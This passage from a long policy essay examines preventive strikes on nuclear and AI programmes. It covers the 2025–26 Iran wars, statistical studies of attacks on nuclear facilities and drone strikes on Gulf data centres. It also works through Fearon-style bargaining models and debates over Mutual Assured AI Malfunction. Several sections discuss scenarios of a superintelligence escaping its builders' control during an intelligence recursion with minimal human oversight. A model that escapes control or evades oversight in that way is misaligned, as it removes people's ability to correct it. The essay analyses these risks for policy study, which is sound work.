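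The officials' estimates differ partly because they were estimating different things. A country might get a few centrifuges running within months but need years to rebuild a whole industry. The estimates are also of little use for judging how soon Iran could build one bomb if it had saved its enriched uranium and had a small hidden plant where it could finish the work. In November 2025 the US National Security Strategy described the programme as "significantly degraded", a weaker claim than Trump's.

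In February 2026, eight months after the first war, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College write in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that the attack targeted Iran's military and senior leaders, and that Iran responded with missiles and drones against American bases and civilian infrastructure across the Middle East. The fighting disrupted the region's energy production. Iran's limited reply to the American bombing in 2025 had been a poor predictor of its response in 2026.

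If the first war delayed an Iranian bomb by two years, fear of a bomb can hardly explain the timing of the second, unless the attackers doubted that estimate. They also had other aims, so the second war doesn't prove that the first one failed.

As long as inspectors cannot account for Iran's enriched uranium, any estimate of the delay includes a guess about where it is.

### What the statistics add

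Case histories can mislead if writers choose the memorable ones. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) tried to collect every case between 1941 and 2000 in which one country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They then tested which features of the two countries made an attack, or serious consideration of one, more likely.

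Attacks were more likely when the two countries had fought each other before, when the country building the facilities was highly autocratic, or when the two had very different foreign policy interests. The estimated coefficient for earlier violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 4.8. Past fighting therefore almost certainly goes with a higher chance of attack, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. According to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, other researchers later reran the original code on the original data and got the same numbers. This confirms the calculation but does not test the result on new cases.

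Fuhrmann and Kreps also found little evidence that the prospect of retaliation or foreign condemnation deterred attackers. This is surprising, because fear of the consequences was part of the reason the United States spared China and North Korea, and India spared Pakistan. One possible explanation is that the data set includes serious plans as well as attacks. An analysis that treats the two alike will miss much of the effect of fear, because it counts a government that dropped its plan out of fear the same as one that attacked.

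In a companion study, the same two political scientists examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 to see whether they worked. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks did less well because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. In November 1943, for example, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, and set production back by a few months. In 1991, American bombers missed many of their targets in Iraq and never attacked some plants because the United States did not know about them.

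The successful attacks came well before the target was close to having a bomb. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use force only as a last resort. An early attack is more likely to work, but the attacker has less evidence that the threat is real and has had less time to try anything else. By the time the evidence is good, the programme may have spread to several sites.

The sample of peacetime attacks is also small. Fuhrmann's survey describes only four outside a continuing war, one on Syria and three on Iraq (in 1981, 1993 and 1998). By 1993, Iraq had lost a war and was under heavy sanctions that were already slowing its programme. A general claim about peacetime attacks is therefore based on two countries, neither of which could retaliate strongly.

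Attackers also chose these targets partly because they were easy. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main facility whose loss would hold up the rest of the programme. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there are 20 nuclear programmes in the world. Five are easy targets, where an attack has an 80% chance of causing a long delay, and 15 are hard ones, where the chance is 20%. If governments attack only the easy targets, 80% of attacks will succeed, although the average chance across all 20 programmes is only 35%. A planner who applied the success rate from Iraq and Syria to Iran would overestimate the chance of a long delay for the same reason.

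There is also a bias in the other direction, because governments tend to attack the programmes that frighten them most, and those may belong to the leaders most determined to rebuild. An attack on a less determined country might have delayed its programme for longer, though there would have been less reason to attack.

The statistics offer almost no guidance on a strike against a nuclear power, because Fuhrmann and Kreps's 2010 study covers only targets without nuclear weapons. The closest case in Fuhrmann's survey is Iraq's missile attack on Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991. The missiles missed by a wide margin, and Israel, under American pressure to stay out of the war, did not retaliate. One failed attack during a war that the United States was already winning is very weak evidence about what China would do if the United States bombed its data centres.

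### The data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, soon after the second war with Iran began, drones hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centres in a military operation. According to Vogt and Kollars, the attacks disrupted services for banks, payment platforms and other customers. About a month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

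Iran justified such attacks on military grounds. After the attack in Dubai, it declared 18 large technology companies, including Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, to be legitimate military targets. Armed forces use commercial data centres, but UNIDIR found no public evidence on whether those Iran attacked were supporting military operations. Vogt and Kollars think Iran mainly wanted to punish American companies and the regional organisations that relied on them, and to threaten more attacks if it did not get its way.

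The attacks are a poor precedent for stopping AI research. Iran wanted to hurt its enemies, and disrupting banking services for a few days would have been enough. An attacker trying to stop a dangerous AI project would have to delay it for months or years. The Amazon sites were ordinary cloud centres, and nobody has suggested that they were being used to train a frontier model. Even if they had been, the company could have resumed training elsewhere from a saved copy, provided it had enough chips.

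Iran was also already at war, so it had less to lose by attacking, and the countries where it hit data centres had no nuclear weapons. Vogt and Kollars expect most American and Chinese data centres to be inside their owners' borders, which gives them some protection from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". A strike on a Chinese data centre would be among the most aggressive attacks.

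The attacks do support the MIRI researchers' narrower point that data centres are easy targets. UNIDIR notes that data centres are costly to protect and that their owners have planned for hackers and natural disasters but not military attack. Governments may respond by adding air defences, moving important computing to safer places or spreading it among more sites, each of which would make a later attack less effective.

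### Errors of intelligence

Anyone who attacks to prevent a future threat relies on intelligence forecasts. In 1964 American analysts underestimated how close China was to a bomb. A year later the US Navy overestimated China's progress, predicting that it would have missile-launching submarines within a few years. Navy officials proposed sinking the first one on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

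An attacker that underestimates a programme may strike too late or miss important sites, while one that overestimates the threat may start a war over a programme that does not exist, as happened in Iraq in 2003. Avoiding one error often makes the other more likely, because a government that acts on weaker evidence will catch more real threats but also attack more imaginary ones.

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. The report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to help assess the cargo, and the assessment was wrong. American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship. Officials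 discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, according to *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026).

The story comes from CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). It is unclear how much blame belongs to the chatbot and how much to the people who trusted it and passed the report on. Biddle writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (2026) that the incident could have led to human extinction, which is possible but unlikely. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001, killing the Chinese pilot, the two governments settled the matter within weeks.

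The United States made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when it accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed the ship for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but nobody died. Boarding a ship is dangerous, but the boarding party can look at the cargo before doing anything irreversible, whereas a government that bombs a data centre because of a mistaken report may never find out what the computers were doing.

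## Models of when a state attacks a rising rival

The United States chose to accept a nuclear-armed China in 1964, but Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 rather than risk Iraq building a nuclear weapon. Political scientists use simple models to explain why a rational government might make either choice.

### The commitment problem

Much of this work builds on *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon tried to explain why states fight at all. War is costly, so both sides would do better to agree in advance on the terms it would have produced. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, the stronger would win a war 80% of the time, and a war would cost each of them 0.2. Fighting is then worth 0.6 to the stronger state (0.8 − 0.2) and nothing to the weaker one (0.2 − 0.2). Any division that gives the stronger state between 0.6 and 1 is at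 least as good for both as a war.

Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational governments might fight anyway. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has a motive to bluff. The other is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain.

Fearon traced preventive war to the commitment problem, a rising state's inability to promise credibly that it will not exploit its future strength. The usual explanation was that a declining state attacks while it still can. Fearon objected that the rising state does not want to be attacked while it is weak, so it should be willing to make concessions now and promise more later. But once it is strong, it will have no reason to keep the promise, and no higher authority can make it do so. The declining state may therefore fight even if it does not expect an attack, because it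 fears the terms it would have to accept later.

### A two-period example

Now suppose the stake is worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.8, and the winner would take the stake in both periods. Fighting would reduce the declining state's payoff by 0.2, so war is worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4 to it.

If the rising state is certain to dominate in the second period, the most it can credibly offer for peace is the whole stake in the first, worth 1, so the declining state does better by attacking. Yet if the rising state's costs are also 0.2, war leaves it with only 0.2, and both states would prefer a deal that gave the declining state the whole stake now and half the stake later. The deal fails because nobody can enforce the second payment.

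The shift in power may also be uncertain, occurring with probability *q*. If it does not happen, the declining state can still threaten a second-period war worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the rival must offer it at least that much. If the rival offers exactly 0.6, the expected value of peace is 1 + 0.6(1 − *q*), and the declining state prefers war only when *q* exceeds one third. The threshold is higher if the declining state bargains better. If it could claim the whole stake whenever the shift did not happen, *q* would have to exceed 60%.

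A slow shift in power is less dangerous than a fast one. If the declining state's chance of winning falls only from 80% to 70%, the rival must still offer it 0.5 in the second period, and peace is worth 1.5 to it. The declining state gains from war only if its chance of winning falls below 60% in a single period.

| Situation | Value of war now | Value of peace | Does war pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
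| Rival certain to dominate | 1.4 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 50% chance that it will dominate | 1.4 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 20% chance that it will dominate | 1.4 | 1.48 | No |
| Chance of winning slips from 80% to 70% | 1.4 | 1.5 | No |
| Rival certain to dominate, but war costs 2 | −0.4 | 1.0 | No |

The cost of 2 in the last row represents nuclear retaliation. It equals the total stake across both periods, so a state never gains from war, even if it expects to get nothing from peace.

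The example covers only the fear of a rival. If the fear is that a superintelligence would escape its builders' control, no concession could make up for the danger, but the rising state would have its own reason to stop. The two governments might still disagree about the danger, or neither might be able to check whether the other had stopped.

### When an attack over AGI is most likely

Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to AGI in a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms and that a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusions.

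Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the study's four variables in the newsletter *Import AI 430*. Each variable has a counterpart in the two-period example.

| Variable | In the example | For AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The expected shift in power | *q*, and how far the chance of winning falls | How fast AGI would change economies and armed forces, and whether the first country's lead would last |
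| How well an attack would work | The 0.8 | Whether AGI depends on a few vulnerable data centres |
| What an attack would cost | The 0.2, or 2 with nuclear retaliation | The risk of escalation to a general war |
| Whether conflict seems inevitable | What the rival would leave the other state in the second period | Whether leaders expect a stronger rival to attack or make extreme demands |

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to come quickly and the first country to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly, a country that is behind has time to catch up.

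One possible explanation for the finding about monopolies is that the country without AGI, though it has more to fear, may have less chance of winning a war. In the example, a state that would win only half the time gets 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8 from war, which is less than the 1 it gets from peace, even if it is certain to be dominated later. A country that already had AGI might be able to attack at much less risk. The nuclear record fits this pattern, since Russell and the American officials who discussed preventive war in the late 1940s wanted to use a monopoly before it ended. The strikes that Stokes wanted Washington to examine in 2026 would also have protected an American lead.

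Burdette and Demelash do not rule out an attack on a nuclear power. They warn that leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they expect a rival to use AGI to destroy them and think they can strike without starting a general war. The first belief changes the result of the example, which has so far counted being dominated as zero. Suppose instead that domination is a loss, which the declining state would also suffer if it fought and was defeated. Even with a war cost of 2, the state does better by fighting once that loss exceeds 1.75. A government that thinks domination is nearly as bad as nuclear war may therefore choose to fight.

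Writers who start from much the same theory judge the likelihood of war differently. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two mechanisms to superintelligence and finds a "significant risk" of war, mainly because of the commitment problem. Burdette and Demelash call the probability low.

### If belief in AGI is itself a cause of war

Clark thinks the study poses a dilemma for people who advise governments about AI. If they convince leaders that AGI will transform the balance of power, they may make war more likely, but if they say nothing, leaders will be unprepared. In the example, a leader who puts *q* at 20% keeps the peace, but attacks if advisers raise that estimate to 50%, even though the technology is the same.

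Silence would probably not help much, because rivals can form their own views. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, predicts that China will follow American AI development closely, partly through espionage. It also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. By this reasoning, their scepticism helps to keep the peace, but a spectacular American success could convince them.

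Advisers who tell governments that the winner of an AI race will dominate the world give each government a reason to race and to attack. Warning that nobody may be able to control superintelligence gives a government a reason to stop its own project, though it could also be a reason to attack someone else's. Exaggerating the military advantage is especially harmful because it raises the risk of war without preparing anyone for a real danger.

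Governments can also make an attack less likely to succeed. If the chance of success in the example falls below 60%, war is no longer worthwhile even for a leader who is certain of being dominated. Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, make a similar case for resilience, without proposing to win the race or slow it.

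This advice conflicts with the plan to enforce a ban by force. Yudkowsky and the MIRI researchers need data centres to stay vulnerable to attack, and MAIM also depends on this. The measures that would discourage China from attacking an American project would also protect a project banned by treaty.

### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also count against it. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished.

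Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and America would not need to. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the electricity, chips and staff it would need. Or the rivals might expect to win, which would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Espionage doesn't solve the problem, because America loses its lead if spies can steal the research, and a rival has more reason to attack if they can't.

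An attacker would still have to fear American nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman answer that it might hope to contain the war by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. As a rough illustration, suppose the attacker in the example loses 0.2 if the victim holds back and 2 if the victim retaliates with nuclear weapons. If the attacker is certain that it would otherwise be dominated, it will strike when it puts the chance of nuclear retaliation below about 22%. If it would lose 10 in a nuclear war, the limit is about 4%.

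The race would be dangerous even without a war. To overpower every rival army and AI system, a superintelligence would probably have to improve very suddenly, which is when its makers would find it hardest to control. If they did control it, a few people in one company or government would hold enough power to overturn American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each government scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these scores, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so even poor verification could be enough.

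But that result depends on the low score for racing alone. If the score is 9 instead of 2, a government needs to be more than 50% confident in the other. If the score is above 10, it should race whatever the other does. A government that expected to control its AI, trusted itself with the power and did not expect an attack might well choose a score above 10.

The argument is therefore strongest against people who say that superintelligence would be decisive and that China knows it, because they can't easily dismiss the danger of a Chinese attack. But if Burdette and Demelash are right that an attack is unlikely, the case against racing depends more on the dangers of losing control and of concentrated power.

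Katzke and Futerman also doubt that a treaty would need the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposes, because they think governments that understood the danger would not want to cheat. For them to be right, this would have to be true of every government able to build superintelligence, including future ones.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

A RAND model leaves open whether racing alone is worthwhile. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a baseline programme or an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one country gets AGI and receives a payoff of *A*, while the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons and war between great powers.

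If both countries choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country gets there first with probability *x*, which is less than 0.5. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). When that gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each does better by accelerating, although both would be better off if neither did. When the gain is smaller than *c*, they are in a coordination game like Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

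Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2, before subtracting the cost.

| Choices | Payoffs if *c* = 1 | Payoffs if *c* = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cautious | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one accelerates | 7 for it, 3 for the other | 5 for it, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

At a cost of 1, both countries accelerate and get 5 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had held back. At a cost of 3, neither gains by accelerating first, but a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still do the same, because it gets 3 by accelerating and 1 by holding back. Each government therefore needs evidence that the other is holding back, even if both agree about the danger.

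Abraham and her colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any of them. Cautious development can be worthwhile if it brings better returns before AGI arrives. With a cost of 1, the returns from caution must be at least 0.11 higher per round than those from accelerating alone if the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, and at least 1 higher if the chance is 50%. Caution is therefore harder to sustain when both countries think AGI is close.

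This model can't show when a state would attack, because its countries choose only how fast to develop AGI. The shared loss includes war, but countries suffer it only when AGI arrives, whereas a preventive attack would come earlier. A credible threat to attack whichever country accelerates would add to that country's expected loss. In the first column of the table, an added loss of more than 1 would remove the incentive to accelerate alone. MAIM relies on a similar effect.

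### Why nuclear powers might hesitate, and when they might not

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would readily attack the other's AI projects, and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war over an activity that looks harmless. Leaders have never dealt with a superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power.

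Fearon himself has doubts about the shift in power. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If he is right, a rival with AGI could not simply dominate a nuclear power, and *q* is low. But leaders act on what they believe, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of losing the ability to retaliate could make them quick to fire in a crisis.

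They also think that a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. This would be most likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Kennedy had photographs of missiles, but *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that intelligence about a rival's AI would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is "no obvious threshold" for attacking. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the use of AI agents to write AI software may already be an early stage of an intelligence explosion, though no government is known to have attacked another's AI project because of it.

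War could also start less directly. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. AI capabilities are also harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so two governments might each enter such a crisis believing they would win. One might not know, for example, that the other had already broken into its computer systems. This is Fearon's problem of private information, which better promises would not solve.

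### What the models leave out

None of these models can predict an attack without reliable numbers, and no such numbers exist for AGI. The models can also explain almost any outcome after the fact. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in 1948, although it expected to lose its nuclear monopoly. Someone using the two-period example could say that the losses from war would have been too great, that *q* was low or that victory was unlikely, and the example would not show which was true.

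The 0.8 is probably generous because a victory in the example settles the matter for good, whereas past attacks on nuclear programmes mostly just delayed them.

The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Fearon deliberately set aside leaders who benefit from war while others bear the burden. Real decisions depend on such leaders and on domestic politics, including election campaigns such as President Johnson's in 1964.

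Finally, "war pays" means only that war leaves the attacker better off. In the first row of the two-period table, the attacker expects 1.4 and its rival 0.2, a total of 1.6, compared with 2 under peace.

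## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and its critics

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March of that year as a way to turn governments' fear of each other's AI projects into a stable system of threats. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models.

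### The argument for MAIM

A state watching a rival build superintelligence has reason to fear both that the rival might use it to dominate everyone else and that the rival might lose control of it, which would threaten everyone, including its makers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), defending the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that a state with sole possession of a superintelligence might be able to undermine nuclear deterrence, for instance with much better missile defences.

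The builder might also keep control of its superintelligence and use its power kindly, but Hendrycks and Khoja think no government would count on that. They write that American promises to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. This is the commitment problem again, so better safety research would only partly reassure a rival. Suppose a rival government counts extinction as 10 units of harm and domination as 5, and expects domination whenever the builder keeps control. If the builder's chance of keeping control rises from 50% to 90%, the expected harm falls only from 7.5 to 5.5.

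Both fears are greatest during what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. A country that started one a few months before its rivals might finish far ahead of them. Human oversight would also be minimal, so even the country's allies would have reason to worry.

States also have the means to act on these fears. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. If every government knows this, each should expect its rivals to wreck any bid for dominance, and so should not make one.

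A state would begin by spying, then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. The most extreme possible response is hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The earlier steps give the rival a chance to stop before the dispute becomes a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several measures to keep this standoff stable. Governments should tell each other which projects they would find intolerable and how they would respond. They should build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. They should also find ways to distinguish dangerous projects from those that only run consumer services, and avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see them as a bid for dominance. Inspections could later replace some of the spying.

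### The prediction and the advice

MAIM is both a prediction that states will sabotage threatening AI projects and advice that they should prepare for this and keep their own projects vulnerable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney found it unclear which the original paper meant. Someone could accept the prediction but reject the advice, concluding that if China is likely to attack American data centres, the United States should protect them.

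In a later essay for IAPS, Oscar Delaney wrote that people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should want remote data centres, cybersecurity below the highest standard, and plans for limited attacks. He said people who prefer the race should want hardened data centres, training spread over many sites, and a promise of severe retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer several critics by arguing that the problems they raise come from the AI race itself, since poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead to a panicked attack even if nobody had ever proposed MAIM. This defends MAIM well as a prediction but less well as advice, because a government that expects such an attack can try to make it fail.

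### How MAIM differs from MAD

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems likely to give a rival dominance or escape its control |
| What the response does | Punishes the attacker | Stops or delays the project |
| How visible the forbidden act is | Usually very visible, since warning systems detect missile launches | Often unclear, since progress is gradual and happens inside computers |
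| Whether the threat survives a first strike | Yes, because enough weapons would survive to retaliate | Uncertain, because a finished superintelligence might block any attack |
| What must stay vulnerable | Each country's population | Each country's AI projects |

Under MAD, a government can afford to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows why with a formula for when a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* the initial cost of attacking. As *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates, the prize must be worth at least

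(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π.

If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, the prize must be worth 102 when the strike has a 50% chance of success, 910 at 10%, and 10,000 at 1%. Doing nothing becomes safer for both sides as retaliation becomes more certain.

In a race to AGI, a country that waits has no such protection. If its rival gets a controllable AGI first, it may be too weak to punish the rival afterwards, and if the rival loses control, both countries suffer. MAIM therefore calls for a response while the project is still unfinished. The threat lapses once the project is finished, unlike a nuclear submarine's threat to retaliate. Michael Mazarr of RAND similarly argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a side that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks can then prevent the attack.

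Mazarr also says MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. During the Cold War, MAD deterred war because neither side could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to launch one. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept the difference. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and say MAIM needs neither retaliation nor proof of who carried out an attack, because sabotage can make a project fail even if its owner never learns who was responsible.

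This answers critics who fault MAIM for lacking MAD's safeguards, but it also means that MAD's success is little evidence that MAIM would work. Attacks on nuclear programmes are closer precedents, and they usually delayed those programmes only for a limited time.

MAD also makes MAIM's threat of sabotage less credible. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider that before sabotaging an American project, and its leaders might accept the risk of domination to avoid a war they thought probable.

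### Hundreds of targets

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, argued in 2025 that the threat behind MAIM was not credible. Mazarr repeats in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit "hundreds of AI-related targets" in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Using them would invite nuclear retaliation, so the other side would have good reason to think the threat was a bluff.

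Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI development is currently easy to disrupt, and that defending it against spies, hackers, missiles and supply problems would take much time and effort and make it harder to stay competitive. The two sides seem to have different tasks in mind. An attacker can interrupt one training run by disabling only the site or sites where it is happening, but must disable most of the country's large data centres to keep it from starting again. If there were 200 and the attacker disabled 90% of them, 20 would remain, which might be enough for another run. So a threat to interrupt a project is fairly believable, and much more so than a threat to end it.

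An attacker must also be willing to act. Most governments see AI training as normal business and a missile attack on a data centre as outrageous, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that this will change in time. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to change once officials understand superintelligence, pointing out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Attitudes may be shifting a little, since by August 2026 a Washington think tank was asking the government to rehearse a decision about such strikes. But nuclear retaliation would be just as destructive even if strikes became more widely accepted.

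### The unclear red line

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by the MIRI researcher David Abecassis, sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, other states must be able to see it happen, and everyone must know where the line is. The other four are that the state can carry out its threat, that it is willing to do so, that the threatened harm outweighs the prize, and that the rival responds to the prospect of harm at all.

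Hendrycks prefers to set the red line at a recursion, in which thousands of AI systems work on improving AI. Abecassis objects that AI takes over research gradually, so a country can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. He adds that a model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, whether or not anyone intended that. Even its developers can't reliably predict what it will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after the main training run. Foreign spies would know less than the developers, and might recognise a fast recursion only when it was too late to respond.

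Abecassis also finds the plan for inspections circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it cannot see, and it needs the inspections to see them. The state might instead have to threaten other AI projects, or property unrelated to AI, until the rival agreed to let inspectors in.

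Jason Ross Arnold raises a related objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), arguing that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model, R1, that cost much less to develop than its American rivals. The opposite mistake is also possible, because if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might take this for a bid for superintelligence.

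Even a small chance of a false alarm adds up over repeated reviews. Suppose American intelligence reviews China's AI projects every month, with a 1% chance each time of wrongly concluding that a recursion is under way. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 45%. If China reviews American projects as often and as accurately, the chance that at least one country has a false alarm rises to about 70%. Officials could wait for confirmation before attacking, but Arnold thinks fear of acting too late would push them to strike early, especially if each side believed the other was about to strike.

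Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the US power grid. Finally, Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talks fail, a state can use mild sabotage to warn its rival that it has gone too far.

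The power grid is only a partial parallel. The United States has not said exactly how large a blackout would bring a nuclear response, but it would certainly notice one. A recursion inside a company's data centre could go unnoticed, and a vague threat is of little use against an act nobody sees. Similarly, mild sabotage is a clear message only if the victim can tell it from an ordinary fault.

### How much time sabotage would buy

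Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks would achieve much, because a country can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere. MIRI's essay points out that developers who discover tampering can go back to an earlier saved version of the model. Destroying hardware by cyberattack is harder still. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11% of the chips in a cluster, a 100-day training run would take about 112 days.

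Abecassis reports that in exercises simulating an AI race, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He had not yet seen sabotage, or even physical strikes, stop AI development.

Delay might still matter in a close race. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States. A six-month delay to the leading American projects would have erased that lead, though it would have been far from enough to stop superintelligence. If each country had delayed the other by six months, the lead would have stayed the same. Sabotage that affects both sides equally is more useful to people who want time for safety research than to a government that wants to catch up.

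Rehman and his colleagues raised a different problem. A country loses its AI programme whether it gives it up to avoid an attack or suffers the attack, so it has little reason not to take the chance. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, a project has a 10% chance of surviving sabotage, and failure wastes spending worth 1. Taking the chance is then worth about 9 (10% of 100, less 90% of 1), while giving up is worth nothing.

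To deter that government, its rival would have to threaten an extra loss of more than 10 if the project failed. Sabotaging the project cannot by itself impose that loss. MIRI's essay similarly concludes that MAIM would probably come to depend on wider attacks as punishment, which are more likely to lead to a general war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. The threat might push a country towards less dangerous methods than a recursion, and money spent on protection would not go to research. They also see deterrence as a route to an agreement. An agreement could change the sums above, because a government that gave up its project in return for its rival doing the same would gain some safety. If it valued that safety at more than 9, it would prefer the agreement to the gamble, even without a threat of punishment.

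They also argue that if a country protected its project heavily and refused to negotiate, this would confirm its hostile intentions. That inference is weak because, after the 2026 drone attacks on data centres in the Gulf, any company could have an ordinary reason to protect its buildings.

### If only missiles would work

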